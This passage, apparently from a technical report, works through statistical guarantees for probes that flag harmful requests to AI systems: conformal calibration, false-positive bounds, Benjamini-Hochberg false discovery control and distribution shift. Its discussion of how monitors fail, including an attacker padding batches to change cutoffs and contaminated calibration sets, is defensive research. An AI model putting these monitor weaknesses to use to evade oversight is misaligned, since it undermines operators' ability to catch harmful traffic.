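The average guarantee needs only exchangeability, but the high-probability bound needs independent negatives. For example, an operator might shuffle a pool of exactly 100 harmless requests, calibrate on 99 and test the last one. The 100 scores are exchangeable but not independent. With $\alpha$ = 20% and $\delta$ = 5%, the binomial sum puts the threshold at the 13th-highest calibration score, so the last request raises an alarm in 13% of shuffles, which meets the target on average. But the 99 calibration requests determine which request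 is left, so for any given calibration set the probability of an alarm is either 0 or 100%. It is 100%, and therefore above 20%, in 13% of shuffles, which is more than twice as often as $\delta$ allows.

Vovk makes the same distinction about his spam experiment, where shuffling made the data exchangeable but not necessarily independent. The difference may be slight in a large data set, but it is more serious when many calibration examples come from one source. Suppose 59 requests come from one randomly chosen user and have nearly identical scores. They are exchangeable with each other, but together they contain about as much information on other users as a single request does. If each user has a typical score, the chance that another user's request scores higher than all 59 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so it exceeds 5% with probability 95%. The 59 negatives in the table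 must therefore be independent, and an operator should count users, tasks or conversations rather than requests if the requests within them resemble each other.

A form of the Beta law holds without independence. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) assumes only that the data form an exchangeable sequence and studies the share of future data points that the prediction sets cover. An infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as though someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every data point independently from it. The long-run share of false alarms therefore follows the same Beta distribution, again ignoring ties. This result applies only if the deployment traffic continues the calibration sequence, which is not the case when one user supplied the calibration set and others supply the traffic.

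For data with other kinds of dependence, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves guarantees with error terms added to $\alpha$. At a target of 0.1%, the bound would double if those terms totaled 0.1 percentage points.

### P-values that hold at every threshold

The binomial sum gives a guarantee for one threshold, with $\alpha$ fixed in advance. An operator may want several thresholds, such as the phishing filter's separate levels for review and blocking, or may want to look at the calibration scores before choosing one. If each of several thresholds has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, the chance that at least one does can be higher than 5%. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that avoid this problem.

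An ordinary conformal p-value has the form $i/(n+1)$. The true FPR of the rule "raise an alarm if $p \le i/(n+1)$" has the same distribution as $U_{(i)}$, the $i$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform numbers, if there are no ties. Their Theorem 4 starts from a list of limits $b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that

$$\Pr\big(U_{(1)} \le b_1,\; U_{(2)} \le b_2,\; \dots,\; U_{(n)} \le b_n\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

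The adjusted p-value replaces $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$ and leaves a p-value of 1 unchanged. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the true FPR of each of these rules is within its limit. For any $t$, the rule "raise an alarm if the adjusted p-value is at most $t$" is one of them, and its limit is at most $t$. So, with the same probability, its true FPR is at most $t$ for all $t$ simultaneously. Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of independent new inputs are also independent, which is useful when applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to a batch.

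Many lists of limits satisfy the condition, and for a detector the best ones are tight at small $i$, since only small p-values lead to alarms. Bates and colleagues use a generalisation of an inequality due to Simes, with a parameter $k$ that they set to $n/2$:

$$b_{n+1-i} = 1 - \delta^{1/k}\left(\frac{i(i-1)\cdots(i-k+1)}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)}\right)^{1/k}.$$

This tightens the limits for small p-values but makes the limits useless for p-values from about one half upwards, where they equal 1. The smallest adjusted p-value is $b_1 = 1-\delta^{2/n}$. With $n$ = 1,000 and $\delta$ = 0.1, it is about 0.0046, compared with 0.001 before the adjustment. An ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.0377.

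At this $\delta$, 1,000 negatives are enough to certify a single threshold at an FPR of about 0.23%, so requiring validity at every threshold doubles the lowest rate the operator can reach. It also doubles the minimum sample, so an alarm at 0.1% needs about 4,600 negatives instead of 2,302.

A better-known alternative is the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart (DKWM) inequality, which limits the gap between the observed and true distributions by the same amount everywhere. It gives

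$$b_i = \min\left\{\frac{i}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},\; 1\right\}.$$

For $n$ = 1,000 and $\delta$ = 0.1, the square root in the DKWM adjustment is 0.0387, so the smallest adjusted p-value is about 0.04. Bates and colleagues write that it would be above 0.1, but that figure doesn't follow from their formula. The smallest adjusted p-value is still nearly nine times as large as with the Simes adjustment, and no input could raise an alarm at a target of 1%.

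A weakness of the Simes adjustment is that its effective significance level for a single test stays at or below about three quarters of $\alpha$, however large the calibration set is. Bates and colleagues therefore also offer a version that finds its limits by simulating sets of uniform random numbers. It matches the Simes limits for very small p-values and is less conservative for larger ones. The binomial sum is still the better choice for an operator who needs only one threshold and can choose $\alpha$ beforehand.

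They also restate their result without p-values, as an upper bound on the FPR at every score threshold. The operator can plot this bound next to the detection rate, pick a threshold after seeing both, and still rely on the bound at that threshold.

### What a test with no false alarms shows

The same arithmetic limits what an operator can learn by testing a finished detector. Suppose it raises no false alarms on $N$ independent negatives that played no part in setting its threshold. If its true FPR were $f$, this would happen with probability $(1-f)^N$. The test rules out, at 95% confidence, every $f$ that makes this probability less than 5%, which leaves

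$$f \le 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

This approximation is often called the rule of three. Zero false alarms in 1,000 trials is consistent with an FPR of 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. To support a claim that the FPR is at most 0.1%, a test needs 2,995 negatives without a false alarm. This is also the minimum for calibration, because the two conditions are the same equation.

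One of Gao's monitors raised no false alarms on 75 test negatives, but the 95% confidence interval for its FPR still extended to 4.8%. The rule of three would give 4%. Gao's limit is higher because the interval is two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which puts the upper limit near $3.7/N$.

A test of the minimum size will often fail a good detector. If the true FPR is 0.05%, half the claimed limit, a test on 2,995 negatives produces no false alarms only about 22% of the time. The general form of the bound, which Vovk compares to his own result, allows for some false alarms. After $k$ false alarms in $N$ trials, the upper limit is the largest FPR $f$ at which $k$ or fewer would occur with probability at least 5%. One false alarm gives a limit of about $4.7/N$, and ten give about $17/N$. A larger test that permits several false alarms is more likely to confirm a detector whose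 true FPR is comfortably below the target.

### Extrapolating the tail or abstaining

An operator who has 1,000 negatives and a target of 0.01%, and who can't get more data, has two options. One is to fit a model to the highest calibration scores and use it to estimate what threshold above them all would meet the target. The other is to abstain, which means the detector raises no alarms at this target because no threshold has the required guarantee.

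Extreme-value theory supplies the usual model for the first option. For many distributions, scores above a high cutoff $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$\Pr(S > u + y \mid S > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ determines how slowly the tail thins out. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential.

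Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 negatives score above $u$, and that a fit to these 50 gives $\sigma = 1$ and $\xi = 0$. For an FPR of 0.01%, only one in 500 of the scores above $u$ may exceed the threshold, which is $u + 6.2$ under the fitted model. If $\xi$ is really 0.2 and $\sigma$ is still 1, the FPR at this threshold is 0.088%, nearly nine times the target. With 50 scores, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.14, which is too large to distinguish the two cases reliably. A confidence interval for the threshold would account for this uncertainty, but would still assume that the model is right.

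That assumption is doubtful for a probe on mixed traffic. Suppose one harmless request in 2,000 is a computer security exercise that scores higher than almost everything else. A sample of 1,000 harmless requests has a 61% chance of containing none of these exercises. The fitted curve would then describe the rest of the traffic well but miss the exercises, which alone could raise the FPR to 0.05%. The parametric approach to Neyman-Pearson classification has a similar difficulty. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) analyses negatives whose features follow a normal distribution, but a probe's highest scores on real requests may not follow such a simple form.

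Gao mentions recent work at Redwood Research that models the shape of the ROC curve at low FPRs, but chooses not to extrapolate. Gao instead abstains when the data are insufficient, as with one monitor that had only 23 independent calibration negatives. A detector that abstains never raises an alarm, so it catches nothing. According to Tong and colleagues, the other options for an operator with a small sample are to accept a higher $\alpha$ or a higher $\delta$. Abstaining is sounder than extrapolating when the operator needs a guarantee, but an extrapolated threshold can still be useful for planning, or as a provisional setting whose alarms people review, provided the operator presents the FPR as an estimate.

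A busy service may not have to abstain for long, because the threshold depends only on the number of negatives and their few highest scores. The operator only needs to label the highest-scoring requests. For a target of 0.01% with 95% confidence, an operator could score 160,000 independent past requests and have reviewers read them from the highest score downwards until they find the tenth harmless one. If at most 1% of the requests are harmful, the sample contains enough negatives for the tenth harmless request's score to serve as the threshold. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, the reviewers would read at most 26 requests. But each harmless request they mistook for a harmful one would lower the threshold, and the true FPR could then exceed the bound.

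## What is proved for a batch of inputs: the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

A bound on the FPR limits how often a harmless input raises an alarm, but not what share of the alarms is false. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) gives an example from particle physics. A search over 200 regions at α = 5% flags about ten by chance, even if none contains anything new. Most of the flagged regions are therefore probably false alarms if the search flags 12, but probably real if it flags 100.

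The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) keeps the FDR, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, at or below a target $q$ that the operator chooses. It works on a batch of $m$ inputs, and the cutoff for an alarm depends on all $m$ p-values.

### The procedure on ten inputs

1. Compute a conformal p-value for each of the $m$ inputs, using the same $n$ calibration negatives.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
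3. Find the largest rank $i$ for which $p_{(i)} \le iq/m$.
4. Raise an alarm on the inputs with the $i$ smallest p-values. If no rank meets the condition, raise no alarms.

The table works through a batch of ten inputs with 199 calibration negatives and $q$ = 10%.

| Rank | p-value | Limit $iq/m$ | Calibration scores at least as high | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0 | 5.0% |
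| 2 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.03 | 5 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | 6 | 8.75% |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.05 | 12 | 13.0% |
| 6 | 0.140 | 0.06 | 27 | 23.3% |
| 7 | 0.310 | 0.07 | 61 | 44.3% |
| 8 | 0.475 | 0.08 | 94 | 59.4% |
| 9 | 0.720 | 0.09 | 143 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.10 | 180 | 90.5% |

Rank 4 is the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit, so BH raises alarms for the inputs at ranks 1 to 4. This includes the input at rank 2, even though its p-value is above its own limit.

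The last column comes from an equivalent form of the rule that needs no p-values. For a score threshold $t$, estimate the false share of alarms as

$$\frac{m}{n+1} \times \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration scores} \ge t\}}{\#\{\text{test scores} \ge t\}},$$

and use the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most $q$. At rank 4, six of the 199 calibration negatives score at least as high as the input. Adding one gives 7/200, or 3.5%, as the estimated chance that a harmless input scores that high. Ten harmless inputs would then produce 0.35 false alarms on average, which is 8.75% of the four alarms. The estimate treats the whole batch as harmless, so it errs on the high side when the batch contains many positives.

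*Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) turns this form into a fast algorithm. The algorithm sorts the calibration and test scores together, starts with the threshold at the bottom, and raises it past one score at a time until the estimate first falls to $q$ or below. The direction matters because the estimate can go up and down. In the example, an operator who started at the top and stopped when the estimate first exceeded $q$ would raise one alarm instead of four.

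### A shared calibration set makes the p-values dependent

Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 proof assumed independent p-values. Conformal p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If the calibration negatives happen to score low, every input in the batch gets a smaller p-value than it should. Bates and colleagues show that, without ties, the p-values of any two harmless inputs have a correlation of exactly $1/(n+2)$, and that any transformation of the p-values, such as taking logarithms, leaves this correlation unchanged.

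With 999 calibration negatives, the correlation between p-values is only about 0.1%, but its effect can add up over a large batch. Fisher's combination test, a standard check for whether a batch contains any positives, sums $-2\ln p$ over the batch and rejects the hypothesis that every input is harmless if the sum is too large. For independent p-values, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom, which gives the cutoff. For conformal p-values, the correlations multiply the variance of the sum by about $1 + m/n$.

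For a batch three times as large as the calibration set, the variance quadruples and the standard deviation doubles. A cutoff meant to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, for a 5% error rate, then lies only 0.82 above it. Bates and colleagues calculate that the true error rate, averaged over calibration sets, is 20.5% when $n$ is large. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, it is at least 71.7%. With a batch a tenth the size of the calibration set, the average error rate would be only about 5.8%. Bates and colleagues also derive a corrected test that rescales the sum.

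BH does not have this problem, because the dependence between conformal p-values is of a kind that it tolerates. The condition is positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), where the subset is the harmless inputs. Call a set $A$ of possible p-value lists increasing if raising any p-value in a list that belongs to $A$ gives another list in $A$. The p-values are PRDS if, for every harmless input $i$ and every increasing set $A$,

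$$\Pr\big((p_1, \dots, p_m) \in A \mid p_i = u\big)$$

never falls as $u$ rises. Roughly, learning that one harmless input has a large p-value never makes it less likely that the others are large too.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that conformal p-values meet this condition when the scores are independent and have no ties. Add one harmless input, $a$, to the calibration negatives to form a group of $n+1$. For every other input $j$, let $C_j$ be the number of scores in the group that are at least as high as $j$'s. These counts do not depend on which member of the group is $a$, so they are independent of $a$'s rank within it. The p-value of $j$ is $C_j/(n+1)$ if $a$ scores higher than $j$, and $(1+C_j)/(n+1)$ if $a$ scores lower. With the counts fixed, a larger p-value for $a$ means a lower rank in the group. As $a$ moves down, it can fall below other inputs but not rise above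 them, so their p-values either stay the same or rise.

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that under PRDS the FDR of BH is at most $\pi_0 q$, where $\pi_0$ is the share of negatives in the batch. For p-values with arbitrary dependence, they had to divide $q$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 9.8 for a batch of 10,000. Mary and Roquain also consider splitting the calibration set into $m$ parts, one for each input, which would make the p-values independent. But splitting 100,000 negatives among 10,000 inputs leaves ten for each, so no p-value could be below 1/11, or about 9%.

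### A proof by counting

The same bound can be proved from the count form of BH without using PRDS. Suppose the batch has $N_0$ negatives. For a given threshold, let $V$ be the number of these that score at or above it, and let $C$ be the number of calibration negatives that do. The proof depends on how the ratio $V/(1+C)$ changes as the threshold rises.

At the lowest threshold, the ratio is $N_0/(n+1)$. As the threshold rises, negatives fall below it one at a time. By exchangeability, the next one to do so is equally likely to be any of the $V+C$ that remain. If it is a test input, $V$ drops by one, and if it is a calibration negative, $C$ drops by one. The expected value of the ratio after this step is

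$$\frac{V}{V+C}\cdot\frac{V-1}{1+C} + \frac{C}{V+C}\cdot\frac{V}{C} = \frac{V}{1+C},$$

which is the same as before. Once $C$ reaches zero, the ratio can only fall. A stopping rule that doesn't look ahead therefore can't push the expected ratio above $N_0/(n+1)$, and the BH algorithm uses such a rule.

When BH stops with $R$ alarms, its condition guarantees that $(1+C)/R \le q(n+1)/m$. The false discovery proportion is then

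$$\frac{V}{R} = \frac{V}{1+C}\cdot\frac{1+C}{R} \le \frac{V}{1+C}\cdot\frac{q(n+1)}{m},$$

and its expected value is at most $qN_0/m = \pi_0 q$.

Mary and Roquain's proof uses this kind of argument. It requires the calibration and test negatives to be exchangeable with each other, but they need not be independent. The proof also assumes that no scores are tied, and Bates and colleagues modify the definition of the p-value to handle ties.

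Mary and Roquain also prove a lower bound, which equals the upper bound when $q(n+1)/m$ is a whole number. The FDR is then exactly $\pi_0 q$ for any probe, so a low FDR is not evidence that a probe works. For example, with a batch of 10,000 inputs containing 10 positives, $q$ = 10% and 99,999 calibration negatives, a perfect probe and one that outputs random numbers both have an FDR of 9.99%. The perfect probe finds all ten positives and raises about one false alarm on average. The random probe raises no alarms in about nine batches out of ten, and in the rest nearly all its alarms are false.

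### Storey's correction

Because BH has an FDR of at most $\pi_0 q$, it is stricter than necessary when many inputs are positive. If half the batch is positive, a target of 10% gives an FDR of at most 5%. An operator who knew $\pi_0$ could run BH at $q/\pi_0$ instead. Storey's correction estimates it from the large p-values, most of which belong to negatives:

$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{1 + \#\{i : p_i > \lambda\}}{m(1-\lambda)}.$$

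In the example with ten inputs and $\lambda$ = 0.5, two p-values exceed 0.5, so the estimate is 3/(10 × 0.5) = 0.6. BH then runs at 10%/0.6, or 16.7%. The limit at rank 5 rises from 0.05 to 0.083, so the input with a p-value of 0.065 becomes a fifth alarm.

Bates and colleagues prove that the corrected procedure keeps the FDR below $q$ for conformal p-values, provided that $\lambda$ is a multiple of $1/(n+1)$. PRDS alone doesn't guarantee this. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) extends their result from independent to exchangeable data. It also reports a simulation in which one random shift affected every point in normally distributed data. With p-values from the exact normal distribution, the FDR under Storey's correction far exceeded the target when the shift was large. With conformal p-values, the FDR stayed within the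 target because the shift moved the calibration and test scores by the same amount.

The correction helps little when harms are rare. If one input in 10,000 is positive, knowing $\pi_0$ exactly would raise a target of 10% to only 10.001%. The correction could help more in a second stage that handles only traffic that a first probe has flagged, where positives are more common. But the harmless requests in that stage are unusual, so they are not exchangeable with ordinary calibration negatives. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a p-value remains valid after selection if it counts only the calibration points that pass the same selection rule. The operator would therefore have to run the calibration negatives through the first probe and keep only those it flags, which may leave very few.

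### How much calibration data rare positives require

The smallest conformal p-value is $1/(n+1)$. To raise $k$ alarms, BH needs $k$ p-values at or below $qk/m$, which is possible only if

$$n + 1 \ge \frac{m}{qk}.$$

The table shows the smallest nonzero number of alarms that BH can raise on a batch of 10,000 inputs with $q$ = 10%.

| Calibration negatives | Fewest alarms possible |
|---|---|
| 999 | 100 |
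| 9,999 | 10 |
| 19,999 | 5 |
| 99,999 | 1 |

Suppose the batch contains ten positives, and a perfect probe scores all of them above every negative. With 999 calibration negatives, BH raises either no alarms or at least 100. To raise any, it would need at least 90 negatives in the batch to outscore the whole calibration set, which happens in fewer than one case in 5,000. Otherwise BH misses all ten positives, even though the probe has separated the two classes. The detector is therefore useless, although its FDR stays under 10%.

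With 9,999 calibration negatives, BH can raise exactly ten alarms only if all ten inputs outscore every calibration negative. If one positive scores below the highest calibration negative and no harmless input takes its place, only nine inputs outscore them all. Nine alarms would need at least 11,111 calibration negatives, so BH raises none. A larger calibration set removes this all-or-nothing behaviour. With 99,999 negatives, BH can raise ten alarms even if nine calibration negatives score above the threshold.

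The number of calibration negatives required depends on the share of inputs that raise alarms, $k/m$, so smaller batches don't reduce it. One alarm in a batch of 1,000 requires as many as ten alarms in a batch of 10,000. In the example of a million requests with 100 harmful ones, of which the detector catches 80, an FDR of about 10% means roughly 89 alarms and at least 112,000 calibration negatives. BH finds the right threshold automatically, but certifying it takes about as much data as setting a fixed threshold with the equivalent FPR, which required about 111,000 calibration negatives.

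With the minimum number of negatives, BH can raise alarms, but it may still miss the positives. Mary and Roquain compare BH on conformal p-values with an ideal version that uses the exact distribution of scores on negatives. If the ideal version can detect $k$ positives, the conformal version comes close to it once $n$ is well above $m/(qk)$. Their proof doesn't specify the constant, but in their simulations the transition to near-ideal performance came at about $n = m/(qk)$. When a large share of the batch was positive and easy to detect, five or ten calibration negatives were enough, however large the batch. They also prove that in the worst case, where $k$ may be as small as one, no procedure using the same data can both control the FDR and match the ideal version if $n$ is much smaller than $m$.

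### What the FDR leaves open

If a batch contains no positives, every alarm is false, so the false discovery proportion is 100% when there is an alarm and zero otherwise. The FDR is then the probability of raising any alarm, as *Almost Controlled* (Lim, 2026) points out. At $q$ = 10%, up to one harmless batch in ten may produce false alarms.

When most batches are harmless, the share of alarms that are false over a longer period can therefore be far higher than $q$. Suppose an operator processes 100 batches, and only one contains positives, ten in all. If a tenth of the 99 harmless batches raise one alarm each, they produce about ten false alarms. The remaining batch might add ten true alarms and one false one. Slightly more than half of all the alarms are then false, although the FDR is at most 10% in each batch. Running BH once on all 100 batches would bound the expected share of false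 alarms for the whole period, but reviewers would receive no alarms until the period ended.

*Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) notes that BH needs all the p-values before it can make any decision. It therefore suits reviewing past traffic better than blocking requests as they arrive. Online methods decide on each p-value in turn.

The bound also holds only on average over calibration sets, so an operator who reuses one set for every batch repeats that set's error. Bates and colleagues ran BH with Storey's correction at a target of 20% on several real data sets, with at most 2,000 calibration negatives. On a data set of handwritten digits, the FDR averaged 20.2% over calibration sets but exceeded 26.6% for a tenth of them. Their adjusted p-values, which are valid for a given calibration set with a chosen probability (here 90%), lowered the 26.6% to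 17.3%, but also lowered the share of outliers detected from 41.7% to 9.6%. On credit card transactions, that share fell only from 67.9% to 61.1%.

The adjustment also requires more calibration data. At 90% confidence, the smallest adjusted p-value is about $4.6/n$, so raising ten alarms in a batch of 10,000 at $q$ = 10% would require about 46,000 calibration negatives instead of 9,999.

Whether an input raises an alarm depends on the rest of the batch. The p-value cutoff is $qk/m$, where $k$ is the number of alarms. If someone sends many obvious attacks, $k$ rises and the cutoff loosens, so a harmless request that would otherwise have passed may raise an alarm. An attacker could also add thousands of harmless requests to a batch, which increases $m$ and tightens the cutoff. The FDR bound still holds in both cases if the other negatives remain exchangeable with the calibration set, but the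 number of attacks caught may fall.

### A fixed threshold or BH

A fixed threshold has the same FPR no matter how common harmful inputs are, while BH adjusts the FPR to keep the share of alarms that are false near its target. The table compares the two for a probe that scores 80% of positives above every negative and the other 20% like negatives. The batch and the calibration set are both large, and the last column gives the minimum calibration set size for BH.

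| Share of inputs that are positive | False share of alarms at a fixed FPR of 0.1% | FPR with BH at q = 10% | False share of alarms with BH | Minimum calibration negatives for BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.88% | 9.0% | about 110 |
| 1% | 11.0% | 0.089% | 9.9% | about 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 55.5% | 0.0089% | 10.0% | about 11,000 |
| 0.01% | 92.6% | 0.00089% | 10.0% | about 112,000 |

With the fixed threshold, the false share ranges from 1% to 93%. BH keeps it at about 10% by reducing the FPR a thousandfold from the top row to the bottom. Where positives are common, BH can also use a looser threshold than the fixed one, which would let a probe with more gradual scores catch more positives.

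The choice depends on what the operator does with an alarm. If an alarm blocks a request, a fixed threshold is preferable. It allows immediate decisions, treats each user independently of the others and limits the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. It also produces a predictable number of false alarms, about α times the number of harmless inputs. If an alarm sends an input to a human reviewer, the share of alarms that are false determines how much of the reviewer's time is wasted. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes FDR control as a way of managing resources for this reason. But if positives are so rare that BH would need 100,000 calibration negatives, an operator with fewer may have to accept a fixed threshold and alarms that are mostly false.

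### Learning the score from the batch

Everything so far has assumed a probe that the operator trained and froze beforehand. Such a probe may miss a new kind of attack that looks different from the positives in its training data. AdaDetect, the method that Marandon and colleagues propose, uses the unlabelled test batch itself to learn what its positives look like:

1. Divide the known negatives into a training part and a calibration part.
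2. Pool the calibration part with the test batch.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the training negatives from the pool.
4. Score every member of the pool by how strongly the classifier assigns it to the pool.
5. Compute conformal p-values from the calibration scores and apply BH.

The training negatives and the pool both contain ordinary harmless inputs, so a classifier can separate the two sets only by learning what distinguishes the positives in the batch. Marandon and colleagues prove that, with a suitable training objective and unlimited data, the resulting score ranks inputs as well as possible, even though most of the pool is harmless.

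The method trains on the calibration negatives, which would invalidate an ordinary conformal p-value. Its p-values remain valid provided that reordering the pool of calibration negatives and test inputs does not change the learned score function. Training gives both groups the same label, with nothing to indicate which group an input came from. A harmless test input is therefore as likely as a calibration negative to get a high score, even if the classifier is poor. If the operator labelled the calibration negatives "negative" and the test inputs "positive", a flexible classifier could memorise the difference, and every harmless test input might then score higher than the whole calibration set.

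Marandon and colleagues got reasonable results in experiments with as many calibration negatives as test inputs. At $q$ = 10%, this lets BH raise as few as ten alarms. For rare harms, though, the classifier has few positives to learn from, since ten in a batch of 10,000 are only 0.05% of a pool of 20,000. It is also more sensitive than a frozen probe to outdated negatives. If harmless traffic has changed since the operator collected them, the classifier will learn to detect that change and give high scores to new but harmless requests. It also needs retraining for every batch.

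Integrative conformal p-values, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, use labelled positives as well as negatives to build the score. Marandon and colleagues object that labelled positives aren't always available and may behave differently from the positives in the batch. This is a minor concern for a detector of known attacks, because the operator usually has some examples, but it is the main difficulty for new attacks.

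### E-values

An e-value is another measure of evidence against the hypothesis that an input is negative. It is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so a large e-value suggests that the input is positive. The e-BH procedure finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ e-values are $m/(qk)$ or more, and raises alarms on the $k$ inputs with the largest e-values.

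e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence between the e-values. If it raises $R$ alarms, each of those inputs has $e_i \ge m/(qR)$, so $1/R \le qe_i/m$. The false discovery proportion is the sum of $1/R$ over the false alarms, so it is at most $q/m$ times the sum of the e-values of all the negatives. The expected value of that sum is at most $N_0$, so the FDR is at most $\pi_0 q$.

Conformal e-values can make e-BH raise exactly the same alarms as BH. Each input that scores at or above the BH threshold gets the value $(n+1)/(1+C)$, where $C$ is again the number of calibration scores at or above the threshold, and all other inputs get zero. The e-values of the negatives add up to $(n+1)V/(1+C)$, which has an expected value of at most $N_0$ by the counting proof above.

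E-values are easy to combine. An operator with probes on several layers can compute an e-value from each and average them, because the average also has an expected value of at most 1 for a negative. But if only one probe out of five detects an attack, averaging divides its e-value by five, and the result may be too small to raise an alarm. E-values also help when the operator reweights the calibration data to correct for a difference from the deployment data, since Lim shows that BH on weighted p-values can exceed its target false discovery rate.

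### Selecting inputs by an outcome nobody has seen

Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès introduced in 2023, tests a hypothesis about an outcome that has not yet been observed, whereas outlier detection tests a hypothesis about where an input comes from. For example, an operator may want to find the conversations that a human reviewer would rate above 7 out of 10 for severity, without paying reviewers to read them all. A false discovery is a selected conversation that the reviewer would rate 7 or lower.

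As Lim describes the method, it requires a labelled calibration sample and a score $V(x, y)$ that increases with the outcome $y$. A simple choice is the actual rating minus the predicted one, $y - \hat\mu(x)$, where a probe could supply the prediction $\hat\mu(x)$. The new conversation has no rating yet, so the method puts the cutoff $c$ in its place. Without ties, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : V(X_i, Y_i) \le V(x, c)\}}{n+1}.$$

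If the probe predicts a rating of 9.5 and the cutoff is 7, the score is 7 − 9.5 = −2.5. If 19 of 999 calibration conversations had ratings at least 2.5 points below their predictions, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 2%. If the new conversation's true rating is 7 or lower, the probe has overestimated it by at least 2.5 points. Its true score then ranks at least as low among the calibration scores as −2.5 does, which is unlikely under exchangeability. The operator computes a p-value for every conversation in the batch and applies BH, which keeps the expected share of selected conversations that were wrongly selected at or below $q$.

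For conformal selection, the calibration sample has to represent all traffic, including the positives. A conformal threshold set on negatives alone remains valid if attacks become ten times as common, but the guarantee for selection assumes that the labelled and new conversations are exchangeable as a whole. If severe conversations become rarer after the operator collects the sample, the share of false selections can exceed $q$, even if the harmless conversations have not changed.

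## What is proved when calibration and deployment data differ

All the guarantees so far require negatives in deployment to be exchangeable with the calibration negatives. The two often differ, and the bound on the false positive rate (FPR) can then fail. This bound depends only on the negatives, so it still holds when an adversary disguises harmful requests, but the detector can miss those requests.

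### How live negatives come to differ

New topics, languages or formats can raise or lower the FPR. A probe for cyberattacks will probably give high scores to harmless questions about penetration testing, so the FPR rises if many security engineers join the service after calibration and falls if they leave. The effect of longer requests depends on how the probe combines token scores. Suppose an operator calibrates on requests of 100 tokens at α = 0.1%, and live requests grow to 1,000 tokens. If the probe takes the highest token score, a harmless request now has about ten times as many chances to contain a token with an unusually high score, and the FPR could approach 1%. If the probe averages over tokens, one such token affects the score of a long request less, and the FPR tends to fall.

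An update to the language model can also raise or lower the FPR, and it affects every request at once. If scores on negatives follow a normal distribution, an FPR of 0.1% puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. An update that raises all scores by half a standard deviation increases the FPR to 0.48%, while lowering them by the same amount reduces it to 0.017% but makes the detector miss more harmful requests.

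Calibrating only on easily cleared cases raises the FPR. Bista and colleagues note that emails confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample, because they come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' confirmations. Suppose an earlier filter clears 99% of harmless requests, nobody reviews the rest, and the filter ranks requests in the same order as the probe. The calibration set then lacks the highest-scoring 1% of negatives. With a target FPR of 0.1%, all of these will raise alarms in deployment, along with 0.1% of the other negatives, giving an actual FPR of 1.099%. Calibrating only on harmless requests that an earlier detector flagged sets the threshold too high, which lowers the FPR. Bista and colleagues recommend sampling so that the calibration set matches the traffic's mix of features, such as the share of emails with full headers.

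Retuning the threshold on the same data usually pushes the FPR up as well. With 9,999 negatives and α = 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Suppose the operator reviews the highest-scoring negatives and deletes five that seem unrepresentative. The conformal rule now picks the ninth-highest of the remaining scores, which was the 14th-highest before. If the five were ordinary traffic, the average FPR is 0.14%. Scoring a harmless conversation repeatedly, which a later section covers, also gives it more chances to raise an alarm.

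### Unnoticed positives in the calibration set

When reviewers mistake harmful requests in the calibration set for harmless ones, the detector usually misses more harmful requests rather than raising more false alarms. Suppose such requests make up a share $\eta$ of the calibration set, and the probe scores them all above every negative. If $\eta$ is greater than α, the threshold falls among the positives and the detector catches only about $\alpha/\eta$ of new harmful requests. At α = 0.1%, a calibration set with 1% unnoticed positives reduces the TPR from 100% to about 10%, while the FPR drops to almost zero. A single harmful request among 9,999 calibration requests has little effect. The threshold becomes the ninth-highest negative score instead of the tenth, and the average FPR is 0.09%.

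Unnoticed positives that score low can raise the FPR, but only slightly. Whatever their scores, the threshold is at least the $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$-th highest score among the true negatives. The average FPR is therefore at most about $\alpha/(1-\eta)$, or 0.101% for α = 0.1% and 1% contamination. The operator should keep the rate of labelling errors well below α, which is hard when α is this small. Reviewers can find the errors that matter most by checking the highest-scoring calibration requests, but they should remove only requests that really are harmful.

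### The bound α + ε

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Let ε be this distance between calibration negatives and live negatives. For any fixed calibration set, "the request scores above the threshold" is an event, so its probability for a live negative is at most ε higher than for a calibration negative. Averaging over calibration sets gives

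$$\text{FPR} \le \alpha + \varepsilon.$$

Bista and colleagues state the bound in this form, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a similar short proof for prediction sets. The table shows how little the bound guarantees at low rates.

| Target α | Bound with ε = 1% | Multiple of the target |
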